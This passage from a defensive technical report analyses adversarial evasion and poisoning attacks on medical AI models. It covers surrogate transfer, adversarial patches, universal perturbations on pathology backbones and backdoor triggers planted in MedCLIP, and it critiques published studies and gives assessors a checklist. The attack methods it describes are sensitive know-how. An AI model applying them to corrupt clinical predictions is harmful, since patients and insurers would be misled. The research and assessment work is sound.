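|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.37% | 1.65 | 2.03 | 2.15 |
| Decision tree | 90.16% | 4.31 | 15.88 | 27.31 |
| Neural network | 91.42% | 10.28 | 13.14 | 27.32 |
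| Logistic regression | 88.11% | 9.28 | 18.93 | 28.21 |

With 30% of the data altered, or about 3,570 records, logistic regression lost 13 times as much accuracy as the random forest. The attacker had the same access, and only the model changed. The choice of model can evidently make a very large difference in this system, so any comparison between attackers has to use the same model.

The evasion tests don't do this. The table gives the published results, with an added column for what each attack needs from the model.

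| Label in the study | Attack | What it needs | Model | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy drop, untargeted | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | HopSkipJump | Decisions | Decision tree | 90.16% | 32.27 | 15.68% |
| White-box | HopSkipJump | Decisions | Neural network | 85.14% | 24.14 | 20.43% |
| White-box | Fast gradient | Weights | Logistic regression | 88.11% | 3.02 | 0.26% |
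| Black-box | Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) | Confidence scores | Random forest | 90.21% | 12.29 | 8.22% |

Comparing the attacks in this table doesn't show how knowledge affects their success, because the model changes along with the attack. HopSkipJump lowered the decision tree's score by 32.27 points and the black-box attack lowered the random forest's by 12.29, which would suggest that knowledge adds about 20 points to an attack's effect. But the fast gradient attack, which unlike HopSkipJump uses the model's weights, lowered logistic regression's score by only 3.02 points, which would suggest that knowledge makes attacks less effective.

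The labels add to the problem, because Mahmood and colleagues class HopSkipJump as a black-box attack. The attack that needs the least knowledge of the model did the most damage, and the one that needs the weights did the least. This doesn't show that knowing less helps an attacker, because the three attacks were tested on different models.

The weak result for the fast gradient attack may have little to do with knowledge. A small budget is a more likely cause than the attack's single step, because one step should do nearly as well as many against a model as simple as logistic regression. The monitor also has only fifteen inputs, so small changes add up to far less than they would across the pixels of a photograph. Carlini and colleagues do warn against relying on this attack alone, because its inventors wanted to show how linear neural networks are, not to build a strong attack.

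HopSkipJump is the only attack in the table with results for two models. It did more damage to the decision tree when the goal was any wrong answer, but was more successful against the neural network when the goal was a specific wrong answer. Which model is more vulnerable therefore depends on the attacker's goal.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The random forest's accuracy before the attack is 95.37% in the poisoning results and 90.21% in the evasion results, and the neural network's is 91.42% and 85.14%. These gaps are larger than the effect of the fast gradient attack. Newaz and colleagues don't explain the gaps, but they may have retrained the models between tests. The highest targeted success rate is 15.68% in their discussion of the results but 20.43% in their table and introduction.

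#### Removing devices and changing the threshold

In two further tests, the researchers varied one aspect of the attack in steps. They first used a decision tree's internal structure to identify the most important devices, which were those measuring glucose, heart rate and blood oxygen. For example, changing a patient's state from high cholesterol to stroke involved the glucose device. They then removed these devices and recorded the highest success rate of any attack.

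| Devices removed | Best success rate | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 14.59% | Carlini & Wagner |
| Glucose and blood oxygen | 12.24% | Carlini & Wagner |
| Glucose, blood oxygen and heart rate | 8.23% | HopSkipJump |

The steady fall doesn't show that attackers do worse when they know less about the devices, because the test doesn't measure knowledge. The researchers may have taken the devices out of the monitor, which would change the target, or only put them out of the attacker's reach, which would reduce the attacker's leverage, in FAIL's terms. The description fits the first reading better, but an assessor should ask the researchers which they did before citing the result. The best attack also changed between the second and third rows, so the figures don't all come from one method.

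The other test limited how far an attacker could alter a reading. Newaz and colleagues call this limit, the perturbation budget, a threshold. ZOO, the only black-box attack, had the highest targeted success at all three thresholds. HopSkipJump and the fast gradient attack had no targeted success at the 10% threshold. In the untargeted tests, HopSkipJump did the most damage and the fast gradient attack did the least.

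Untargeted ZOO caused the same drop, 8.28 points, with a budget of 10% as with 20%. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that success rises with the budget, and a flat result suggests that the attack isn't making use of the larger one. If the target was again the random forest, this is plausibly because ZOO makes tiny changes to the input and measures how the confidence scores change. A forest's scores change in jumps, so most tiny changes to the input don't affect them. A better black-box attack might have done more damage, which would make the study's black-box figures too low.

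#### How the same monitor could answer the question

None of these tests varies the four kinds of knowledge separately, so none can show that success rises with any of them. The simulated monitor would suit a test that does. A tester could keep one neural network, choose 1,000 records it classifies correctly, and fix a goal and several budgets. A white-box attack would give an upper bound on success. The tester would then withhold the weights, which aren't on the 2020 list and would make most of the listed items redundant, and give the attacker all four items plus a surrogate. Finally, the tester could remove each item in turn.

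| Item removed | What the attacker uses instead |
|---|---|
| Data distribution | Records from other devices or another group of patients |
| System architecture | A surrogate that omits some devices and treats the others as unrelated |
| Output labels | A guessed list of states, with some missing or merged |
| Model type | A random forest as surrogate for the neural network |

The six pairs would come next, followed by a single random change per record. With the original data and code, someone who already knows the tools could probably do this in a few days.

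### The FAIL experiments

Suciu and colleagues limited one aspect of the attacker's knowledge or capability at a time, though not on medical data. They altered images to fool a network that reads handwritten digits. They also poisoned a classifier of everyday photographs and an Android malware detector by planting altered training examples, so that each retrained model would get one chosen case wrong. The table gives the percentage of all attempts that fooled the target. The brackets show how much the attacker had, could see or could change, or which substitute the attacker used.

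| What was limited | Digits, evasion | Photographs, poisoning | Android apps, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 74 | 50 |
| Features, severely | 3 (32%) | 67 (39%) | 5 (20%) |
| Features, partly | 7 (62%) | 74 (66%) | 13 (60%) |
| Algorithm, first substitute | 10 (fewer layers) | 68 (fewer layers) | 42 (other training method) |
| Algorithm, second substitute | 20 (narrower layers) | 72 (narrower layers) | 48 (other settings) |
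| Instances, part of the training set | 18 (70%) | 76 (70%) | 27 (10%) |
| Leverage | 4 (18%), 34 (41%), 80 (62%) | 72 (25%), 76 (50%), 79 (75%) | 32 (about 40%) |

The table treats the image percentages for features as the share of each image the attacker could still see. Suciu and colleagues describe them as the share removed, but the borders they cropped were three and six pixels wide, which leaves roughly those percentages of the image.

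Two of the digit results cast doubt on the apparent finding that every kind of knowledge is extremely valuable. An attacker who could see the whole image but couldn't change its three-pixel border succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 7% for an attacker who couldn't see that border. The border of these images is nearly always blank, so it is hard to believe that seeing it raises the success rate by 73 percentage points.

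A more likely explanation is that the second attacker also lost access to the target's weights, because someone who sees only cropped images has to train a surrogate on them. The same happened in the tests that limited knowledge of the algorithm and the training data. Suciu and colleagues attribute the fall from 80% to 18% to the missing training images, but losing the weights may account for some or most of it. The experiment needed one more attacker, who has every feature, the right network design and the full training set but trains a separate copy of the model.

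Poisoning the photograph classifier worked about equally well whatever the attacker lacked, with all success rates between 67% and 79%. With 100 attempts in each test, a true rate of 74% would often give results anywhere from 65% to 83%, so these differences don't show that any item mattered. Three of the rates were higher than the full-knowledge rate. The researchers suggest that limited leverage, which let the attacker alter only part of each image, made the planted images less conspicuous and therefore more effective. That may be true, but an attacker with full leverage could have chosen to alter only the same part, so the full-knowledge attack wasn't the best one available.

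The malware results are the most informative, because they come from 1,717 attacks and the model is simple enough for an attacker with the right data and method to reproduce. Hiding features from the attacker reduced success from 50% to 13% or 5%, while hiding the training method or its settings made much less difference. An attacker with a tenth of the real training set (8,514 apps) succeeded 27% of the time. With the same number of similar apps from outside the training set, the success rate was 24%, and with 43,865 it was 39%, so in this test a large substitute dataset helped more than a small part of the real one.

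The malware tests also combined two limits on the attacker. Limiting leverage alone lowered the attack success rate by 18 percentage points, and cutting the training data to a tenth lowered it by 23. Both limits together lowered it from 50% to 17%, a drop of 33 points, which is less than the 41-point sum of the separate drops. The effects overlap a little, so a defender who imposed both limits would gain less than the separate figures suggest.

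Attackers with partial knowledge may also misjudge their chances. In the digit-classification attack where the surrogate had too few layers, the attacker succeeded 99% of the time against the surrogate but 10% against the target. An assessor who took the 99% figure from a paper would overstate the risk about tenfold.

Suciu and colleagues conclude that secret features and limited leverage are the most promising protections for the malware detector. In a fourth test, they poisoned a model that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach. The results support the point about leverage, since 63% of attacks succeeded in one scenario and 5% in another where the attacker could influence fewer features. Hospitals can't take a ranking from these tests, because the order of importance changes from one test to another and a blank border on a handwritten digit has no obvious counterpart in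 a chest X-ray.

### A checklist for reading such studies

The questions below apply to any study that claims to measure the effect of an attacker's knowledge, with answers for three of the studies above. If the attackers faced different models, the study can't support a comparison between the attackers, whatever the other answers are. A missing noise control is less serious when attacks succeed nearly 100% of the time on a model that is usually right.

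| Question | Newaz, patient monitor | Suciu, digits | Curl, medical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did every attacker face the same trained model? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Were the goal and the size of the change the same? | Goal yes, size unclear | Goal yes, but the average change varied more than sixfold | Yes |
| Did only one item of knowledge change at a time? | No | Only for leverage | No, design and weights changed together |
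| Did each attack use the knowledge its label claims? | Not HopSkipJump | Yes | Doubtful for the combined attack |
| Is the accuracy before the attack given? | Yes, but it differs between tables | Yes, 98.95% | No |
| Is there a random-noise control? | No | No | No |
| Did success rise with the budget? | Not for ZOO between 10% and 20% | Not tested | Barely |
| Was success measured on the target? | Yes | Yes, and on the surrogate | Yes |
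| Is the task clinical? | Yes, simulated | No | Yes, but the networks had no medical training |

If a reader can contact the researchers, it is worth asking for a single file with a row for each test case and columns for the correct label, the model's prediction before the attack, and each attacker's result. Most testing software can produce this file without rerunning anything. It shows whether the attackers were tested on the same cases and which successes were cases the model already got wrong, and it lets the reader compare any two attackers patient by patient.

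## Knowing the model: algorithm, architecture and weights

Knowledge of a model has four layers, and outsiders often have three of them. A vendor who says nobody outside the company knows the model may mean only that nobody outside has the final weights. The table shows who has each layer for the invented retinal screening product from the threat-model example.

| Layer | Retinal product | Who has it |
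|---|---|---|
| Algorithm family | A neural network, not a random forest | Anyone, from the journal article |
| Architecture | ResNet-50 | Anyone, from the journal article |
| Starting weights | A public file | Anyone, by download |
| Final weights | The file on the vendor's server | Vendor engineers, partner sites |

Starting weights come from pre-training, in which developers train a network on a large general dataset before training it on medical images. The usual dataset has been ImageNet, a public collection of labelled everyday photographs. A file of starting weights fits only one architecture, so anyone who has the file also knows the architecture. Someone with the final weights doesn't need the other three layers of knowledge. Some models have no pre-trained weights, either because the developer began with random numbers or because the model is a random forest.

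### How much of an attack carries over

An attacker without the final weights has to calculate the attack on a surrogate and hope that it transfers. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* derives how much of the effect to expect on the target, assuming that the loss changes roughly linearly with small changes to the input. It also assumes that the budget $\epsilon$ limits the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), not the change to each pixel.

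An attacker with the target's weights moves the input a distance $\epsilon$ along the target's gradient, which raises the loss by $\epsilon$ times the length of that gradient. An attacker with a surrogate moves the input the same distance along the surrogate's gradient. The target's loss then rises only to the extent that the two gradients point the same way, which the cosine of the angle between them measures:

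$$\Delta \ell \;\approx\; \underbrace{\epsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x \ell \rVert_2}_{\text{white-box gain}} \times \cos\phi, \qquad \cos\phi = \frac{\nabla_x \hat\ell^{\,\top}\, \nabla_x \ell}{\lVert \nabla_x \hat\ell \rVert_2\, \lVert \nabla_x \ell \rVert_2}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the target's loss and $\hat\ell$ is the surrogate's. A cosine of 1 means the surrogate is as good as the target, and a cosine of 0 means the surrogate is useless. With a negative cosine, the attack pushes the target towards the right answer.

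The first section's invented model, which has 10,000 inputs, illustrates a cosine of 0.3. Each of its weights was 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker who knew every sign could lower a patient's score $z$ by 2, from 1 to −1, which took the probability $p$ from 0.73 to 0.27. Suppose a surrogate has weights of the same size, but only 6,500 have the right sign. An attacker who uses it changes the inputs for the other 3,500 in the wrong direction. The cosine is (6,500 − 3,500) / 10,000 = 0.3, so the score falls by only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, from 1 to 0.4. The probability $p$ falls to 0.60, and the model still gives the right answer.

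An attack's success rate depends on how close the patients are to the threshold as well as on the cosine. If their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the white-box attack fools the model on essentially all of them, and the surrogate attack, with a cosine of 0.3, fools it on 30%. If all the scores are between 0 and 0.5, both attacks succeed every time. The surrogate attacker could match the white-box attack by using a budget 3.3 times as large. Hiding the weights therefore protects a model mainly by forcing the attacker to make bigger changes, which helps only if a person or system would notice them.

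The white-box gain in the formula depends only on the target, so a vulnerable target is easy to attack even with a poor surrogate. If the invented model's weights were 0.02 and the patient's score were still 1, the white-box gain would be 4, and a cosine of 0.3 would lower the score by 1.2, enough to change the answer. Developers can shrink the gradient through regularisation, which penalises large weights during training. In tests on handwritten digits and Android malware, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* found that strongly regularised models were harder to fool than weakly regularised ones of the same type. However, gradient size can't be used to compare how vulnerable different types of model are.

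The surrogate's complexity also matters. A complex model's loss has many bumps that depend on the particular examples in its training set, and an attack can end up on a bump that the target's loss doesn't have. Simpler surrogates give steadier gradients. In the digit test, the researchers trained the targets on 5,900 images of eights and nines and the surrogates on 5,900 different ones. Attacks built on the simpler surrogates transferred better on average, even with only a fifth of the surrogate data. A vendor who tests a product using attacks from a single complex surrogate could therefore underestimate the risk.

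An outsider can't calculate the cosine because it requires the target's gradient. The vendor could do so without running any attacks, by training a few surrogates of the kind an outsider might build and averaging the cosine over some test images. In the digit and malware tests, attacks transferred better when the cosine was higher. Calculating it is an easy first check, but it doesn't replace an attack test because the formula ignores the curvature of a deep network's loss.

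### When only the final weights are secret

Finlayson and colleagues ran their white-box and surrogate attacks on three tasks: the retinal screening described earlier, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays, and melanoma on skin photographs. All their networks were ResNet-50s pre-trained on ImageNet, and the surrogate and target were apparently trained on the same public images, so the surrogate attacker lacked only the target's final weights. The table gives the target's accuracy.

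| Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, final weights known | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, final weights hidden | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, final weights known | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, final weights hidden | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |
| Patch cut from an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

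The researchers don't explain why hiding the final weights protected the skin classifier so much better than the retinal one. The formula suggests that the two skin networks' gradients were less aligned or that the skin target was less vulnerable, but the researchers measured neither.

How much knowing the weights helps an attacker also depends on the attack. A patch is a visible square that an attacker designs once and can paste onto any image. On skin photographs, the patch designed on the surrogate cut the target's accuracy to 1.37%, so hiding the weights gave almost no protection. This is probably because a patch can change its pixels by any amount, which can make up for a poor cosine. The 37.9% is therefore evidence that skin products are safer only if something in the clinic would stop a visible patch.

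Katzir and Elovici (2021) argue in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that transfer is much less of a threat than such results suggest. They gave the attacker the target's architecture, training method and full training set, and trained 100 targets that differed from the surrogate only in their random starting weights. They then crafted 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 handwritten digits. On average, an example fooled 8% of the targets, compared with 36% when they used photographs of everyday objects and a larger network.

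Katzir and Elovici also found that the attacker couldn't predict which examples would work. They crafted matching examples on two surrogates that differed only in their random starting weights and compared the results on the same targets. When they excluded examples that fooled no target, the results from the two surrogates matched only 27% of the time. They conclude that attackers who need to be sure of success won't rely on transfer. They give the case of someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system, who wouldn't accept a 20% chance of being caught.

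The 8% probably underestimates what a determined attacker could do. The attack method produced examples that only just crossed the surrogate's decision boundary (the line between one answer and another), so a small difference in the target's boundary was enough to defeat them. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* recommends pushing each example as far past the boundary as the budget allows so that it transfers better. The networks also started from different random weights, whereas Finlayson and colleagues' networks all started from the same public weights.

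The point about unpredictability is stronger, but it matters less in a clinic than at an airport. If an invisibly altered scan fails to fool the model, the reading is correct and probably nobody notices the attempt. A clinician committing fraud on hundreds of claims could therefore tolerate many failures, but someone who needs a wrong reading for one particular patient could not. An assessor can reasonably rate the threat from the second attacker lower if that attacker lacks the weights.

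### Starting weights or architecture?

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) hid the starting weights and the architecture from the attacker separately. The three tasks were to detect retinal damage in photographs of the eye, 14 kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays, and, in small patches of microscope images, breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. For each task they trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 models, some pre-trained on ImageNet and some starting from random weights. The attacker never had the final weights and couldn't query the target model.

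The researchers chose a budget of 1% of the pixel range, the largest that still looked subtle to them. As a noise control, they randomly shuffled each adversarial change around the image. At this budget, the shuffled changes lowered the AUC by at most 0.01, so the attacks didn't work simply by degrading the image.

The table gives the target's AUC, averaged over two attack methods and both architectures. Lower figures mean a more successful attack.

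| Target's start | Surrogate's start | Surrogate's architecture | Eye | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | No attack | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pre-trained | Pre-trained | Right | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pre-trained | Pre-trained | Wrong | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Pre-trained | Random | Right | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Pre-trained | Random | Wrong | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
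| Random | No attack | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random | Random | Right | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random | Random | Wrong | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random | Pre-trained | Right | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random | Pre-trained | Wrong | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

For the pre-trained eye model, matching the pre-training helped the attacker far more than matching the architecture. A surrogate with the same pre-training but a different architecture cut the AUC from 0.94 to 0.24, while one with the same architecture but randomly initialized weights cut it only to 0.80. An assessment that records only that the architecture is ResNet-50 and public would omit the more important fact, which is how the model was pre-trained.

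A surrogate with the wrong architecture can't start from the same weights as the target, because one architecture's weights can't be loaded into another, but it can be pre-trained on the same images. In the eye task, it was therefore enough for the attacker to know that the developer had pre-trained on ImageNet, which was the default at the time and easy to guess.

On chest X-rays, knowing either the target model's architecture or its pre-training helped the attacker much less than knowing both. Attacks built on a surrogate model that matched neither cut the target's AUC from 0.78 to 0.59, so keeping both secret would still have left the target seriously vulnerable. Matching only the architecture lowered the AUC by a further 0.04 and matching only the pre-training by a further 0.09, while matching both lowered it by a further 0.28.

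The lymph node task didn't follow the pattern. When the surrogate had the wrong architecture, the AUC was 0.75 with or without pre-training. When the architectures matched, attacks between two pre-trained networks were less successful (AUC 0.61) than attacks between two randomly initialised networks (AUC 0.41).

Bortsova and colleagues think the reason is how much each task benefits from pre-training on ImageNet. Pre-training raised the eye model's clean AUC from 0.86 to 0.94 and the chest model's from 0.75 to 0.78, but left the lymph node model's at 0.87. A network that gains a lot from pre-training probably keeps more of what it learned there, so two such networks end up with more similar decision boundaries than two networks that gain nothing.

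This is plausible, but it rests on three tasks and doesn't explain why the lymph node result reversed instead of disappearing. When the researchers trained the lymph node targets on a tenth of the data, attacks transferred slightly better between pre-trained networks, even though pre-training still didn't improve clean performance.

The reversal also compares two different targets, so it doesn't show what the attacker gained from knowing how the target was initialized. In all six comparisons where the target stayed the same and the surrogate had the right architecture, attacks did more damage when the surrogate was initialized the same way as the target. Even for the pre-trained lymph node model, matching the initialization lowered the AUC under attack from 0.71 to 0.61.

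An assessor can ask a vendor how much pre-training improved the product, since the developers may well have measured this. If the improvement was large, the assessor has reason to treat the starting weights as valuable to an attacker. Bortsova and colleagues also suggest that developers of sensitive systems consider avoiding standard components.

### Medical foundation models

When these experiments were done, developers mostly adapted networks trained on everyday photographs. Many now start from a medical foundation model, a large network pre-trained on a broad collection of medical data. They use it as a backbone, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and add a small classifier, or head, which turns the features into a diagnosis. Many of these backbones are free to download, so competing companies' products may share one.

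Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, tested seven public backbones for microscope images of tissue. They used one of them, UNI2-h, to design a single noise pattern that would change the backbone's features as much as possible when added to an image. They then added the pattern to new images and gave them to all seven backbones, each with a simple head that sorted tissue into nine types.

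| Backbone | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h, used to design the pattern | About 97% | 12.27% |
| Virchow2 | 97.23% | 25.52% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.42% | 48.69% |

Guessing among nine types would be right about 11% of the time. The attack needed 900 images and 13 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. The attacker never used the head, so a company that downloads a backbone and keeps only its own head secret gains very little protection.

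The perturbation limit was large, though, at 20, apparently on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. That is about 8% of the range and nearly eight times the limit Bortsova and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals but don't report testing this with pathologists. The pattern was also weaker on tissue from another collection, where accuracy fell by about 20% across the models.

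The figures in the table don't show how much it would help to hide a backbone's weights, because the three backbones may not be equally vulnerable. For Prov-GigaPath, the fair comparison is with a pattern designed on Prov-GigaPath itself. Wang and colleagues designed a pattern on each backbone and tested it on all of them. They report that each pattern consistently did serious damage to the backbone it was designed on and also transferred to the others. They also designed patterns on several backbones at once. Adding more backbones made the patterns work more evenly on unfamiliar models, but the backbones used in the design still lost markedly more accuracy than the others. So knowing the exact backbone still helps, even though an attacker can do a lot of damage without it.

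They suggest that the pattern transfers because the backbones have all learned similar ways of representing tissue. If so, pathology may no longer be an exception to the effect of pre-training, since these backbones learned from tissue images rather than everyday photographs. But the pattern may also transfer because all seven backbones are vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and calculate how the squares relate to one another. All seven use squares 14 pixels wide by default, and the noise pattern often has a visible grid that lines up with them. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

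Wang and colleagues also claim that attackers could compromise proprietary and even regulated products without access to the model. They did not demonstrate this, because they tested only public backbones with simple heads. A company may have retrained the whole backbone on its own images, which would move the final weights away from the public ones.

#### Does retraining the backbone help?

In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested this on everyday photographs. They built 352 models from 21 public backbones, retraining either the whole network or only the layers they added on top. They then attacked each model with surrogates built from the same backbone, which gave about 20,000 surrogate-target pairs.

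Surrogate attacks came close to white-box performance when the developer had trained only the added layers, but were much less effective when the developer had retrained the whole network. Not knowing which of the two the developer had done hurt the attacker most, followed by not knowing the dataset. The number of added layers hardly mattered.

However, full retraining didn't stop a simpler attack that used only the public backbone. Like the pathology attack, it altered each image to change the backbone's features, and it worked well no matter how the developer had trained the target. This suggests that an attacker with the backbone can do more than the surrogate attacks showed. Full retraining may be worthwhile, but a vendor shouldn't claim it as protection without testing the model against an attack on the backbone.

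Arakelyan and colleagues' results also suggest that knowing the details of the later training added little once the attacker had the backbone's weights. They conclude more strongly that having those weights is at least as useful as knowing every detail of the later training without them. But the surrogates used to test this came from the same public backbone, so those attackers also had the starting weights and should have done at least as well as the attacker who had only the backbone. The claim that backbone attacks beat strong black-box methods is also doubtful, because the black-box attacker could send only 10 queries per image and such methods commonly need thousands.

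An assessor building a threat model should ask the vendor which backbone the product uses and whether the vendor retrained all of it. A hospital should also find out whether two of its products share a backbone before using one to double-check the other. If they do, a single altered image might fool both.

#### Models that nobody can download

*When Background Matters* (2026) tests a transfer attack on models that read medical images and answer in text. The attack works on models that the attacker can't download, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored 0.408 against Gemini on a measure called medical attack success, while an earlier method scored 0.274. The new attack scored 0.672 against InternVL, whose weights are public, and 0.340 against MedVLM-R1, a specialised medical model.

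The rise from 0.274 to 0.408 came from a better attack, so a published black-box result is a lower limit on what attackers without the weights can do. The researchers suggest that Gemini and MedVLM-R1 did better than InternVL because they reason before answering. That may be right, but the models differ in many other ways, including their training data. A fair test would compare the same model with and without reasoning.

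Attacks can also transfer much better in one direction than in the other. *BAPLe++* (2026) reports a poisoning attack in which hidden triggers planted through MedCLIP, a model that links medical images with text, worked almost as well on the similar BioMedCLIP. Triggers planted through BioMedCLIP lost much of their strength on MedCLIP. Evasion attacks can be just as uneven, because transfer also depends on how vulnerable the target is, and that can differ between two models even though the cosine is the same in both directions. Attacks on a public model may therefore transfer to a vendor's product even if attacks on the product don't transfer to the public model.

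### Attacks across model families

Many older medical products use convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, while newer ones often use transformers. An attacker's surrogate may be one kind and the target the other. There seems to be little good evidence on how well attacks transfer between the two on medical images. Wang and colleagues expect their attack to work on convolutional networks with minor changes, but they leave testing this to future work. A pattern tied to a transformer's grid might not transfer well.

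A study of 18 networks by Su and others, cited by Bortsova and colleagues, found that attacks on everyday photographs transferred only within a family of networks, such as DenseNet. This is a reason to expect a different design to give some protection, but the eye results show that much of that protection can disappear when both networks are pre-trained on the same images. Until someone tests whether attacks transfer between convolutional networks and transformers in medical models, an assessor should assume that they do.

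Hospitals also use random forests and other tree-based models, especially for patient records and monitor readings. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether glucose is above a certain value, so it has no useful gradient. An attacker can instead craft the attack on a surrogate that has one. In Katzir and Elovici's tests, the same altered digits that fooled 8% of the neural networks fooled 74% of the random forests, even though the attacker was unfamiliar with that type of model.

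*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* gives a likely reason. In one tree, the answer depended on whether one pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. That pixel was usually black in one digit and bright in the other, and training had set the threshold just above black. The attack changed the answer by raising the pixel from 0 to 0.028. Because the attack altered nearly every pixel slightly, it probably crossed at least one such threshold on every path through the tree.

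The same researchers found forests much harder to fool in Android malware detection. The attacker could add at most 30 of 5,000 yes-or-no features to an app, and those changes were unlikely to affect every tree in the forest. An attacker's chances against a forest may therefore depend mostly on how many inputs they can change. Someone who can alter every reading from a bedside monitor is like the digit attacker, while someone who can edit two fields in a patient's record is closer to the malware attacker.

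Clinical thresholds may also be harder to exploit than those in the digit test. Healthy and sick patients' glucose readings overlap, so a tree would probably put its threshold in the middle of the range, where a small change affects only borderline patients. A field that is zero for most people, such as the number of previous admissions, is more like the black pixel in that test.

Patient records restrict attackers in ways that images don't. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on attacks against models that use tabular data. It notes that some fields, such as blood group and date of birth, can't change, others accept only certain values, and related fields have to agree. An attack that ignores these limits may be impossible in a hospital even if it transfers perfectly between models in a test.

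Assessors should also check how a study defines its transfer rate. Dyrmishi and colleagues define it as the share of examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 records, of which 200 fool the surrogate, and 150 of those also fool the target. The transfer rate is 75%, but only 15% of the altered records fooled both models.

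## Knowing the training data

An attacker without the final weights needs data to train a surrogate. Most published tests give the attacker the target's own training data. Bortsova and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, every earlier study of black-box attacks on medical imaging did this, and *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (2024) says the same of most research on transfer attacks. The assumption is fair if the vendor trained only on public images, but it overstates an outsider's access if the vendor used private hospital records.

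The table orders an attacker's possible data from most to least useful, using the invented retinal screening product as the example.

| What the attacker has | Example | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The exact training records | The public photographs named in the journal article | A surrogate trained on the same patients |
| Other records from the same source | New photographs from a hospital that supplied training data | A surrogate trained on similar patients and the same cameras |
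| Another hospital's records | Photographs from the billing clinician's own clinic | A surrogate trained on different patients and perhaps different cameras |
| Public data for the same task | A downloaded collection that the vendor didn't use | The same, but the labels may need converting |
| Value ranges alone | The usual brightness of a photograph | Changes that look normal, but no surrogate |
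| Unrelated images | Holiday photographs | An attack calculated on a model the attacker already has |

The order of the rows is only a rough guide. In Suciu and colleagues' malware test, a large collection of similar apps was more useful to the attacker than a tenth of the real training set. The last two rows are also hard to rank because knowing the ranges helps an attacker avoid notice, while unrelated images help the attacker calculate the change.

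Attackers use data to train a surrogate model or to calculate an attack on a model they already have. Some studies seem to disagree about whether attackers need medical data because they tested different uses.

### The records or the architecture?

Bortsova and colleagues tested the first job on the three imaging tasks described in the previous section, using models that all started from random weights. They split each task's data into two halves with no patients in common and trained the targets on the first half. They trained the surrogates on the first half, the second half, or roughly half of the second half. Each half contained about 39,000 eye photographs, 43,000 chest X-rays or 147,000 small microscope images of lymph nodes.

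The table gives the target's AUC.

| Surrogate's training records | Surrogate's architecture | Eye | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same as the target's | Right | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Other patients | Right | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Other patients, half as many | Right | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Same as the target's | Wrong | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
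| Other patients | Wrong | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Other patients, half as many | Wrong | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The rise in the target's AUC under attack measures how much each missing piece of information weakened the attack. On the eye task, for example, the AUC rose by 0.12, from 0.44 to 0.56, when the attacker lacked the training records.

| What the attacker loses | Eye | Chest | Lymph node |
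|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Architecture | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

On the eye task, not knowing the training records reduced the attack's success about as much as not knowing the architecture, and knowing neither reduced it by nearly the sum of the two. On chest X-rays, not knowing the architecture reduced success twice as much as not knowing the records. The architecture also mattered slightly more on the lymph node task, but the researchers trained only one surrogate for each combination of architecture and dataset, so a gap of 0.04 is weak evidence.

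Attacks that already lacked either the right architecture or the right records give better evidence that architecture matters. When the surrogate had the wrong architecture, also training it on the wrong records lowered the attack's success by only another 0.01 on chest X-rays and 0.03 on lymph nodes. When it had the wrong records, also giving it the wrong architecture lowered success by another 0.09 on chest X-rays and 0.07 on lymph nodes. A vendor of a chest X-ray product who already hides the architecture may therefore gain little by also hiding the data.

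Neither kind of secrecy made the models safe. When the attacker knew the architecture but not the training records, the scores of the eye and chest models both fell to 0.56, barely better than chance.

In Bortsova and colleagues' table, using other patients' records raised the average AUC under attack by 27% on the eye task and 63% on the lymph node task. In their discussion, they put both rises at 30–40%, so the table is the better source to quote.

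A more extreme example comes from *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, where the attacker had the clinical dataset for a microscopy-based malaria detector but didn't know that the detector was a transformer. At the largest budget, the altered images reduced the attacker's own convolutional network to 0% accuracy, but the target still classified 82% correctly. Because the study covers one task and one surrogate, it is only weak evidence that attacks don't transfer between convolutional networks and transformers.

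#### How many records the attacker has

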